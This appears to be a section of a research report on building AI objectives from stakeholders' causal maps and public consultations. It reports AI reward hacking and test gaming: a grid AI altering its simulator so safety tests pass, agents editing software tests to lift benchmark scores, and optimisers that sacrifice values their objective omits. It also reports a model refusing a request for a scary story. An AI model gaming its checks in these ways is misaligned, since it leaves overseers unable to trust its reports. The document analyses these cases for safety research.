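Their lending model illustrates what a workshop might find. Only longer loans, not a lower credit-score threshold, raised both groups' scores. In the map, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and leads to more loans, while defaulting lowers the score and makes the next loan harder to get. A lower threshold brings in more borrowers without improving their chances of repaying, so more of them default. Longer loans slow the defaults and give borrowers more time to build their scores. Borrowers may well know about the long-term damage from a default, while the lender's accounts show only the unpaid debt.

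One follow-up began with a workshop at the Data for Black Lives conference in January 2019. Some participants kept meeting monthly and modelled racial bias in diagnostic algorithms. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023) presents the result, which the participants first took to a system dynamics conference in 2020. They found that racial groups start from very different conditions, and that for some groups, improving the algorithm alone would do little to improve health.

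This finding is useful because it concerns whether to build or improve an algorithm at all. If patients can't get treatment after a diagnosis, a more accurate diagnosis won't help them much. Kusner and Loftus similarly warn that when ethnicity affects almost every factor in a causal map, an algorithm may only cover up a system that needs deeper change.

There seems to be no published case of a deployed AI system whose objective came from such a workshop. The hospital software got a better target because outside researchers had unusual access to its data. Google has since worked on software to help people build these maps, including a platform called SYMBIOSIS.

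### From a map to an objective

The hospital case suggests how a group could use its map to choose an objective. It would first mark the ends. Patients want to stay well and avoid emergencies, while the insurer wants to spend less. The group can include both ends, but it should measure them separately instead of using spending as a sign of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems look for the patients with the greatest needs because they assume these patients will benefit most from the programme. But someone with badly controlled diabetes might benefit more than someone with a more advanced illness who already has all the care that can help. Ideally, the score would therefore predict how much the programme would help each patient, which the hospital could estimate with a randomised trial.

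Until it has that estimate, the group needs a proxy. It should list the candidates and ask what else could change each one. Total cost falls when people can't get care, while avoidable cost may rise, because people who can't see a doctor may end up in the emergency department. A count of chronic conditions is better, but doctors can record only the conditions they find, so the count still misses some illness in people they rarely see.

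An invented example with four patients and two places shows how much the choice of what to predict matters. Treating a condition fully costs $2,000 a year, and a patient who misses part of that care costs proportionally less.

| Patient | Actual conditions | Share of needed care received | Yearly cost | Diagnosed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 5 | 100% | $10,000 | 5 |
| Gus | 6 | 60% | $7,200 | 6 |
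| Hal | 4 | 100% | $8,000 | 4 |
| Ida | 7 | 30% | $4,200 | 3 |

Ranking by cost selects Fay and Hal, who have nine conditions between them. Ranking by diagnosed conditions selects Gus and Fay, who have 11. The two sickest patients are Ida and Gus, who have 13, but neither ranking selects Ida. Switching from cost to diagnosed conditions closes half of the four-condition gap, but anyone who checked the result only against diagnoses would think it had closed the whole gap.

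The next step is to add constraints for problems the proxy can't solve. The hospital could offer a check-up to everyone who hasn't seen a doctor for a year before it ranks anyone. If the check-up found Ida's other four conditions, she would move to the top of the list. The group could also set a minimum number of ordinary appointments so the programme doesn't take staff away from everyone else.

Finally, the group should choose what to monitor. The hospital could compare how ill Black and White patients are at the same score, as Obermeyer's team did. It could also give full examinations to a random sample of low-scoring patients to find sick people its ordinary records miss.

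The group may still disagree about ends. Suppose its members care only about the shares of total cost and illness that the top 3% account for. They can use swing weights to compare the three models Obermeyer's team trained. Anyone who gives illness less than about 47% of the weight should choose the total-cost model, and anyone who gives it more than about 53% should choose the chronic-conditions model. The avoidable-cost model is the best choice only between those two figures, even though it looks like a natural compromise.

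### When a system acts on its score

The hospital software predicted costs but couldn't change them. A system that also controls appointments or budgets can change the numbers that determine its score, so omissions from its objective matter more.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI system whose objective covers only some of the things people value. The things people value all compete for limited resources. If one that the objective omits is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to raise its own score. So if the system settles into a stable state, every omitted thing will be at its minimum.

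In one example, a website's owners value advertising revenue, good conversations, varied content and the community's well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and conversations will push both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. This raises the system's score from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the total value from 20 to 14.1.

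That loss stops at zero, but in other cases the loss has no limit. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI scheduler only for the health of patients in the care programme. Each extra hour of nursing helps them half as much as the hour before, and taking that hour from other patients does twice as much harm as taking the previous one.

| Hours moved | Benefit to programme patients | Harm to other patients | Net effect |
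|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | +7 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 31 | −15.5 |

The scheduler's score improves in every row, so maximizing it would not lead the scheduler to stop at two hours. The early results would also convince the managers that the objective was working.

The theorem gives the exact condition under which this kind of harm has no limit. Let s be the state of the world, U(s) its value to people, and C(s) ≤ 0 the limit on resources. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Here this roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds and at least one thing the objective omits can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push the world's value below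 any given level.

These assumptions don't always hold. The theorem treats everything people value as competing for the same resources, but some of these things help each other. For example, treating one patient's infection also protects others. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective and that the system optimises indefinitely. A causal map can help by showing which ends omitted from the objective a system could sacrifice to raise its score. If the group sets a minimum for one of these ends, the system can't reduce it without limit, but the group can do this only for ends that someone thought to put on the map.

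Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is a system that leaves everything outside its objective unchanged, which is hard to build because nobody can list everything. The other is to correct the objective repeatedly. At each review, people choose the things with the highest *sensitivity*,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the value gained per unit of resource spent on thing i. In the hospital, the first hour moved brings a benefit of 8 for a harm of 1. After two hours, the next one would bring a benefit of 2 for a harm of 4, so the managers should redirect the scheduler to the other patients. If they wait until it has moved five hours, they are too late.

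The remedy depends on people seeing the full state of the world, including what the objective omits. Managers who don't track the other patients won't know when to intervene. The system must also change things slowly enough for people to react and must not destroy anything for no gain. Without that last condition, the safest choice in the model is to switch the system off immediately.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

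An objective can also go wrong by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means to an end can ruin an objective.

Their example could describe a clinic, with numbers chosen for illustration. A patient waiting for treatment has a 1% chance of starting it each day. Treatment takes one unpleasant day, which scores −1. The patient recovers the next day, which scores 200, and then waits for the next illness. A cycle takes 102 days on average, so the average score is (200 − 1)/102 ≈ 1.95 per day.

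Now suppose the designers score each day of treatment at +10 because treatment leads to recovery. Curing patients then scores an average of (200 + 10)/102 = 2.06 per day, but keeping someone in treatment forever scores 10 per day. An AI system that maximised this score would never let anyone recover, and the true result would be −1 per day, the worst possible.

The problem arises when the end is valuable but rare and the means is easy to repeat. It can also arise when the designer has made no mistake, because developers often train AI systems on people's choices between short examples of behaviour. A person may prefer one example because of what they expect to happen next. If the training method assumes that the person cares only about what the example shows, it will treat the means as valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove this for one common method in a simplified setting.

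This is a strong argument for marking ends explicitly on a map. Choosing vegetables over ice cream doesn't show whether someone likes vegetables or wants to be healthy, but asking them why might. To speed up training, designers may still want to reward some means. If they do, they should check whether the system could get more reward by repeating the means than by reaching the end.

### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

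A newer theorem suggests that no map could be detailed enough for a very capable system. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold. That threshold can be no higher than what a policy that knows nothing about the world would achieve.

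Under their assumptions, a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. D measures the distance between the safety threshold v and a number q, which is close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal:

D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

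Dividing by p accounts for the need for backup plans. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the objective has to specify safe alternatives for the many cases where the first choice is impossible.

With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = 1/1,000,000, D is about 2.3 and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The pooled flounder map, with 27 factors and eight bits for each cell of its matrix, would contain less than one kilobyte. That would be far below the minimum, but other methods could meet it.

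Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be much worse. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody knows the values of p and q for a real system, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much information such a system would need.

The basic theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. This is usually false, which is why a causal map is useful. If a system learns that people want children to be healthy, it can infer something about every outcome in which children are ill. An extension of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, which is still more pessimistic than most human values seem to justify.

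The paper's example of a power grid shows both the value and the limits of a map. An AI system is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A map that listed the causes of outages might have revealed the danger of loosening the limits. It probably wouldn't have included the simulator, because the designers thought of it as a measuring instrument, not as part of the system being mapped.

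The paper recommends either limiting how hard a system optimises or updating its objective as it works. It proves that, under mild conditions, some system with limited optimisation can do better than one with no information, even if its objective contains very little. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, this favours treating a map as a draft that people keep correcting.

### The system may learn something else

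Choosing an objective doesn't ensure that a trained system will pursue it. Developers often use an objective to adjust a model during training and then deploy the model without further changes. Its behavior then depends on what it learned, which may differ from what the developers intended.

A system may also learn to game its grading. In their paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of AI agents that altered software tests to improve their benchmark scores. Better goals on a causal map would not necessarily prevent this, because the agents exploit how they are graded. Developers could use the map to choose independent measures and keep them out of training. If the system's training score improved while those measures got worse, developers would have reason to suspect gaming.

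### Who benefits from participation?

Some critics doubt that participation will give affected people much influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make a project look legitimate. They also argue that participation is work and that companies may take people's knowledge without paying or crediting them.

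In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues support participation but warn that companies can co-opt it. Two of them, Isaac and Prabhakaran, also co-wrote the 2020 proposal for community-based system dynamics, so the warning comes partly from people who favour the method.

Martin and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They say communities should be partners and not just sources of data, and they want to train people to build models for their own purposes. They also recognise that a precise map of a group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit them. An insurer, for example, could discourage expensive patients from seeking treatment by using a map of the barriers to care.

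However, training people to draw maps doesn't give them power over the product. If patients had objected to using cost as the target, the hospital software's manufacturer could have used it anyway. Kusner and Loftus suggest a rotating panel of stakeholders and experts, possibly within a new international regulator, to investigate the effects of algorithms. Such a panel would be more independent than a workshop run by the manufacturer, but it would need access to the software's data and the authority to demand changes.

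A company that wants patients' help should pay them and let them decide who may see the map. Before the workshop, it should say in writing whether patients can reject a target or stop the project. If they can do neither, it should call the workshop a consultation and not claim that patients set the objective.

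## Public input into AI rules without a causal map

Several projects have asked people what an AI system should do, whereas patients had no say in what the hospital software predicted. These projects collected votes, short statements, rankings or interviews, but no causal maps. Their results show how much developers can learn, and what they can miss, without such maps.

### Votes on what an AI should do

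WeBuildAI (2019), one of the first such projects, dealt with a narrow decision. A Pittsburgh non-profit collects surplus food and must choose which organisation gets each donation. Each member of a small group of its staff, donors, volunteers and recipients built a model of how they would choose, using factors such as travel time and local poverty. For every donation, each model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks, and recommended the top scorers to the staff.

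A participant who gave travel time a large weight might have cared about the volunteers' free time, or might have believed that long drives make volunteers quit, and the weight doesn't show which. Records of how long volunteers stay could test the second reason but not the first.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked the much broader question of what rules a chatbot should follow. The team, from the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, put this question to 1,002 American adults. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates and nonsense.

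Software sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If everyone in one group and half of the other agreed, the score was 0.5. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed the support of about 85% of each. This is far more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the method a kind of majority rule.

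Such a strict rule drops statements that divide people. One statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed, so the final list gives no guidance on that conflict. A "pass" also lowers the score as much as a "disagree", so someone who passes because they don't know whether a rule would prevent harm counts against it, even if they would accept the rule if it did.

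The team turned the successful statements into 75 principles, called a *constitution*. It trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. These tests didn't measure whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well models follow specific principles.

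One of the public's principles favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused and the other model wrote one. The people who supported the principle may have been thinking of threats, of children or of machines taking over. The votes don't show which, so the developers can't tell whether these people would have wanted the refusal.

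### A graph of values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that statements like these are too vague to guide a model. They give "The AI should not give advice" as one example of a shared value from the earlier project, but participants had voted it down. Their criticism of vagueness still applies to many of the statements that passed.

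A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. It asked participants what they pay attention to when they make such choices, and kept only the considerations they valued as ends in themselves. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a talk with an old friend might look for one that is open and feels intimate, but only intimacy would count as a value.

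Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and their answers became the arrows of a *moral graph*. An arrow from value A to value B means that people who learn to choose by B no longer need A in that situation. B may clarify what was important about A or balance it with something else.

Such an arrow records which value people judge wiser, not a causal claim. Suppose parents judge "help the child understand the rule" wiser than "insist on obedience". The arrow doesn't mean that understanding the rule will make children behave better. But some parents may have made that judgment because they expect better behavior, and would change their minds if it didn't follow. So although the interview filters out means, beliefs about means can still affect how people compare values.

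Causal assumptions also appear within the values. One consideration in the abortion case was whether the chatbot could help the woman find people with more life experience, who could give her perspective. That assumes talking to them would help her, though they might pressure her instead.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought abortion advice often ranked at the top, although nobody had named these women as experts in advance. This is an advantage over averaging, which can hide what a few people know. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work.

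### Asking people why

More recent projects have asked people for their reasons. In 2025, OpenAI had over 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI found that people mostly agreed with the document, and it adopted some of the changes that their disagreements suggested, choosing which ones itself.

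*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a choice alone can mislead. In its example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks for the question again in English, and a longer one asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply and explained in writing that the short one sounded snarky and dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude instead that people like detail.

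The method, Grounded Constitutional AI, drew on two existing collections of text instead of asking the public a new question. One contained annotators' reasons for preferring a response, and the other contained survey answers about the principles AI should follow. A language model rewrote these as general principles, and software grouped similar ones. The method scored the principles from annotators by how well they predicted people's choices, and those from the survey by how closely the statements in each group agreed. The top five principles from each source formed a constitution.

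The team showed 51 people this constitution and one that an older method had inferred from choices alone. Forty preferred the new one for governing AI in the United States. This result doesn't show that the reasons caused the preference, because the older method also lacked the survey answers. All 70 comments in which participants said they valued safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those subjects were much more common in the survey than in the annotators' reasons. A fairer comparison would give both methods the survey answers and only one the reasons.

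Bell and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders never saw the principles before the software selected them, and say that developers should discuss and ratify the result with stakeholders. The method also turns causal claims into rules without checking the claims. For example, one principle calls for step-by-step instructions "to facilitate user understanding and task completion", but it would take an experiment to find out whether such instructions help.

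### A vote against medical advice

Suppose a chatbot's developer asks Paula and Ravi whether it should give medical advice. Paula values correct advice at 1 and a harmful mistake at −9. If the chatbot makes a harmful mistake with probability p, she expects

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p.

She thinks p is 20%, so she expects −1 and votes no. Ravi also votes no, because he thinks only a person who can answer for a mistake should give medical advice.

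Two years later, trials show that a new model makes harmful mistakes 5% of the time. Paula now expects +0.5 and would vote yes, though her values haven't changed. Ravi would still vote no. A developer who had recorded only the two votes would keep enforcing a ban that Paula no longer wants, and wouldn't know that trial results could change her mind but not Ravi's.

One consultation shows how hard such votes are to interpret. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) worked with about 1,500 Americans and a group of experts to develop rules for how AI assistants should handle medical questions. They scored each public suggestion by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. They then used language models to turn the highest-scoring suggestions into draft clauses, selected among these, and revised them with experts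 and the public.

In the final vote, 75% supported the policy as a whole. The least popular clause, with 63% support, required the assistant to answer general questions with a range of research and links rather than a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. People might have voted for it because they feared mistakes, believed such decisions belong to doctors, or just liked having links.

The policy also has a clause, which 74% supported, that it should change as AI's capabilities evolve. This was sensible, since the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. But the clause doesn't specify which rule should change or what evidence would justify changing it. If the participants had recorded the error rate they feared, a developer could now check whether the rule is still justified.

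The projects differ in what they recorded besides people's choices:

| Project | What people gave besides a choice | What it was used for |
|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Weights on factors such as travel time | Ranking recipients |
| Huang and colleagues | New statements for others to vote on | Principles for training |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | What they pay attention to when choosing | Defining the values in the graph |
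| Konya and colleagues | Reasons for and against the draft policy | Informing the final voters |
| OpenAI (2025) | Explanations of their rankings | Proposing changes to the Model Spec |
| Bell and colleagues | Annotators' reasons and survey answers | Writing principles |

Konya's team brought the reasons into the public debate by showing a selection to the 1,000 people who voted last. None of these uses required anyone to separate forecasts from values, so the developers still had no list of what to test.

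### What experts disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to make that separation for public arguments about the risks of AI. They used transcripts of long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on people and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

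The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They also added premises that a speaker left unsaid but the argument needed to make sense. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most resting on four to seven premises. About 42% of the value judgments were unstated, compared with 5% of the forecasts.

The team then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on three subjects: human extinction, jobs and human relationships. Where two conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a *root* if it would remain even after the speakers had settled their other differences. For comparison, the team calculated how common each kind of premise was in the arguments overall. The table gives the average share of roots, with that comparison figure in brackets:

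| Subject | Causal claims | Forecasts | Current facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) |
| Jobs | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) |
| Relationships | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the roots in the debate about extinction and 86% in the debate about jobs. Value judgments account for only 11% and 7%. They make up about a third of all clashes in the debate about relationships, but that debate had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the excess over the comparison figure.

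Two of the researchers' examples illustrate this. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant when a failure allows no second chance. By contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the chatbot maker Eugenia Kuyda's claim that AI companions reduce loneliness. He thinks real human contact is better, so another study of loneliness wouldn't settle their disagreement.

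Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. However, the students compared the arguments with summaries that language models had written, and they didn't check the later decisions about which premises clashed. Language models also decided which clashes were roots. Nobody asked LeCun whether settling one point would have changed his mind about another.

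An *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together, offers some independent support. Koçak and colleagues cite one by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), who brought together small groups of experts on both sides of the AI risk debate. The experts also disagreed mainly about causal models and forecasts, but their views converged little over months of structured discussion. A factual dispute may therefore not be settled soon, because although job losses will show up in statistics, nobody can safely test whether humanity would get a second chance.

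### Would the public argue the same way?

The podcast's guests are mostly experts, and many build or study AI for a living. They are used to defending claims about technology, and the interviews focus on science. Members of the public might give more weight to fairness, religion or control over their own lives. The researchers also point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinions.

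The public consultations can't fill this gap, because most of them looked for agreement. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the typical statement was about as divisive as one that 80% of voters accept and 5% reject. The two conflicting statements about liberty and the common good are weak evidence of what divides people when they choose the subject themselves, because the organisers wrote both and marked them as potentially controversial before anyone voted.

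The finding about experts is a good reason to ask the public about forecasts, but not to assume that forecasts explain most of the public's disagreements. The debate about relationships is a reason for caution, since many people use chatbots for company and may disagree about what a good relationship is.

### Thousands of voters and no single problem

In the studies that Özesmi and Özesmi reviewed, people needed 40 to 90 minutes to draw a map. At the $12 to $15 an hour that Konya and colleagues paid, paying a thousand participants would cost between $8,000 and $22,500. That is affordable, given that recruiting people for Konya and colleagues' whole medical consultation cost about $12,000. Facilitation is the greater difficulty, because with one interviewer per participant, the same thousand maps would take 17 to 38 weeks of full-time work, not counting the time needed to merge the factors.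 A chatbot could do some of the interviewing, as one did for the moral graph.

A developer doesn't need a map from everyone, though. A few dozen people with varied experience could draw maps, and thousands could then vote on the objectives and answer questions about the few arrows that affect the choice. This would keep most of a survey's scale. The small group would still determine which causes the others were asked about, so the survey should let people add missing causes.

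The harder objection is that a general assistant has no single problem to map. The Pittsburgh non-profit had one decision with a limited set of factors, but a chatbot may explain a blood test, write a bedtime story and advise on a divorce within an hour. A map that covered all of these would either be enormous or use factors such as "helpfulness" and "harm", whose causes differ from one conversation to the next. LaCroix argues that conflicts between values also increase as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people.

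Short principles can cover this variety because they leave the details to the model. "Be honest" applies to both the blood test and the divorce, and no map could cover both as briefly. For many everyday requests, a short principle is probably enough, and mapping would be a waste of effort.

A developer can treat each subject where mistakes are serious separately, as Konya's team did by running separate consultations on medical advice, vaccines and armed conflict. A causal map of medical advice could include how often the assistant is wrong, whether users check its answers and whether they put off seeing a doctor. Even this map may be too broad, since putting off a visit is far more harmful with a stroke than with a cold.

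### Answers that serve a conclusion

People may also start from a conclusion and choose causal claims that support it. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine doctor may draw an arrow from AI advice to missed cancers only because it supports a ban. The developer might then mistake the objection for a factual dispute and pay for a study that would not change that person's view.

Koçak and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, who found that Americans with greater scientific literacy were more divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change. Better-informed people may just be better at defending their side. The podcast study can't detect such reasoning, because its method assumes that each argument is coherent and supplies the missing premises. An argument that a speaker made up after taking a side would look as coherent as one that had persuaded them.

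People can also answer strategically to get the result they want, and rules that protect minorities may encourage this. Under the rule Huang's team used, a coordinated bloc large enough to form its own opinion group could block any statement, because a share near zero in one group brings the product close to zero. The rule Konya's team used is harder to exploit this way because its groups are demographic. A bloc would have to make up a large part of one age group, religion or party.

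Klingefjord and colleagues expect values to be harder to fake than opinions, because only people who regularly live by a value know what it leads them to notice. They report encouraging results with people who repeat political slogans, but leave sophisticated manipulation to later work. A skilled campaigner, or anyone with a chatbot, could probably describe a value convincingly without holding it.

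A causal map gives people more places to exaggerate than a vote does, but it also makes some exaggerations possible to catch. For example, if someone who votes against AI medical advice also claims that one answer in five will harm someone, a trial can show whether that claim is false, which nobody can do for the vote itself.

A developer can look for both problems by asking one more question after the vote. It could ask people who oppose medical advice from the assistant because of mistakes whether they would still oppose it if trials showed that the assistant made fewer harmful errors than a family doctor. If most say yes, the developer should stop treating accuracy as the main issue and ask what else they object to. If most say no, it should run the trial, publish the results and hold the vote again, since some people will find a new reason to object once their first one no longer applies.

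## Causal maps drafted by language models

A mapping workshop holds about twenty people, while the most popular AI systems have more than a billion users each. Including even one in a thousand users of one such system would take about 50,000 workshops. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, might allow more people to take part by interviewing them, turning their answers into maps, merging the maps and explaining the result.

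### Explaining a map in plain language

Most people need training to read a causal loop diagram. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes a Google Research platform meant to remove that need. It combines a library of published system models, sorted by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, with a chat assistant that explains diagrams in plain language and drafts new ones from a description. Martin also co-wrote the 2020 proposal for community-based system dynamics. The team hopes AI developers will use the library to understand a problem before deciding what to build.

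The team measured the performance of only the software that sorts papers by goal. Of the labels the software assigned, 86% were correct, and it assigned 67% of the labels it should have. The team ran only "cursory tests" on the chat assistant, so the study can't show whether the assistant's explanations and drafts are accurate.

Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested explanations by giving seven Gemini and Claude models a simulation and an analysis of its feedback loops, then checking whether each explanation contained all the key facts. The models passed between three and five of the six tests. That isn't good enough for a workshop, because people who hear a wrong explanation of a map can't meaningfully approve it.

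### From interviews to arrows

Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan (2025), in *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*, tested the whole process from interview to finished map. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. Their software conducted 163 online interviews, each up to 19 minutes long, about the problems facing the United States and their causes. GPT-4 then listed every causal claim in the transcripts, with a word-for-word quotation for each. The team rejected any claim whose quotation didn't match the transcript.

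GPT-4 found 1,024 links, 89% as many as the 1,154 that the researchers counted themselves. Just 65% of GPT-4's links were free of faults such as a reversed arrow or a wish recorded as a fact. That leaves about 666 sound links, so GPT-4 correctly found at most 58% of the links the researchers counted.

Causal Map (2025), the company whose software coded the interviews, got better results on 15 pages of material from an agriculture and nutrition programme. After several rounds of revision, 84% of GPT-4's links had no faults, or 87% when the team supplied factor names that human experts had used for the same text. But the sample came from only three sources and was relatively easy, and the software's makers ran the test.

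Machine interviews are cheap enough that, at scale, checking the links they produce would become the bottleneck. Powell's team spent about $60 on model fees, and at the same rate 10,000 interviews would cost about $3,700. Those interviews would produce some 63,000 links, and a person who spent one minute checking each would need over 1,000 hours.

The maps also contain few links. The interviews yielded about six per person, compared with the average of 37 that Özesmi and Özesmi found in hand-drawn maps. A developer would learn a little from each of many people, and would probably miss the longer explanations that averaging already disadvantages.

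Privacy is another limit. Powell and colleagues advise against using the method for sensitive material because the interviews pass through OpenAI's servers. A developer could avoid this by running a model on its own computers. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) found that the best model that can be run this way, Kimi K2.5, passed 77% of 53 diagram tests, compared with 89% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

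### Recording what someone said, or what experts believe

Metcalf and Schoenberg used the same 53 tests. In most, the factors have nonsense names so that a model can't answer from memory. Given the statement that more blims lead to fewer dorps, for example, the model has to draw an arrow from blims to dorps with a minus sign. In other tests, a model has to add links to an existing map without damaging the rest. Three tests use real subjects, such as a pandemic, and check whether the model's map includes the links that experts consider essential.

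| Model | Turning text into a map (24 tests) | Adding to a map (8 tests) | Including experts' essential links (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 1 |

Three tests are too few to rank the models on real subjects, and companies have since released newer models. The more lasting problem is that no test covers recording an unusual belief about a familiar subject, which is the ability stakeholder mapping most requires.

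In the flounder study, the environmental groups expected more fish to lead to less fishing. A language model trained mostly on text that says the opposite might reverse their arrow or add one they never mentioned. Tests about blims and dorps can't detect these changes, because the model's training text doesn't cover them. The tests on real subjects could even reward the changes, since they give credit for experts' links and don't penalise extra ones. A better test would use interviews in which people contradict common beliefs, and count how many of their claims appear unchanged in the map.

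Models already show signs of adding too much. Leitch found that when instructions limited the size of a map, models on companies' servers invented extra links in 33% of tests, and models on his own computer did so in 49%. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that the mechanisms a model suggests may sound plausible but lack evidence, or may reverse cause and effect.

But a strict rule against additions would lose some of what people mean. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, the language models classified about a third of the causal claims as unstated. Someone who says "we need more buses because the high street is dying" probably believes that buses bring shoppers, and an interviewer can ask whether they do believe this. The software should mark every inferred arrow and leave it out of the person's map until the person confirms it.

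### Adding a machine's map to the experts' map

Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, use a language model as an extra participant. They tried their method on the causes of population change:

1. The team wrote a short account of why fertility falls and populations age.
2. Experts drew a map in three group sessions and a workshop.
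3. ChatGPT-4o drew its own map from the team's account, and the team questioned it about unclear factors and loops that didn't close.
4. The team merged the two maps.
5. ChatGPT compared the merged map with a collection of research, including 28 journal articles, and proposed changes with supporting passages.
6. A panel of specialists reviewed the result and asked for further changes, such as dividing the population into age groups.

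The team credits ChatGPT with adding feedback loops about education, urbanisation and modernisation, but the account it worked from had already named female education and urbanisation as causes, so these were hardly independent discoveries. The paper gives no scores for the experts' map before and after the merger, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT's map improved it. The paper cites a 2024 test in which another tool found only about 60% of the links in experts' models.

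The two maps also gave conflicting accounts of fertility. The experts' map put it in the context of local society and policy, while ChatGPT's linked it more to modernisation and globalisation than to government decisions. Izadbakhsh and colleagues call these views complementary, but a government deciding whether to pay for childcare needs to know which is right, and the merged map doesn't show the conflict.

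Checking links against published research is a sensible way to catch invented ones, but it can also remove knowledge that nobody has published. Parents in Portland said that heavy drinking at sports clubs discouraged them from letting their children join. A literature search might well have found no support for that link, though such local knowledge is a main reason for asking parents.

### What disappears when software merges maps

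Software can merge thousands of factor names by grouping those with similar meanings. Powell's team reduced its interviews to a map with 11 factors, which covered 42% of the claims. One factor, "International conflict", included both "military strengthening" and "military weakening", so an arrow into it no longer shows whether people expected strengthening or weakening. Merging can therefore hide opposite claims before anyone averages them.

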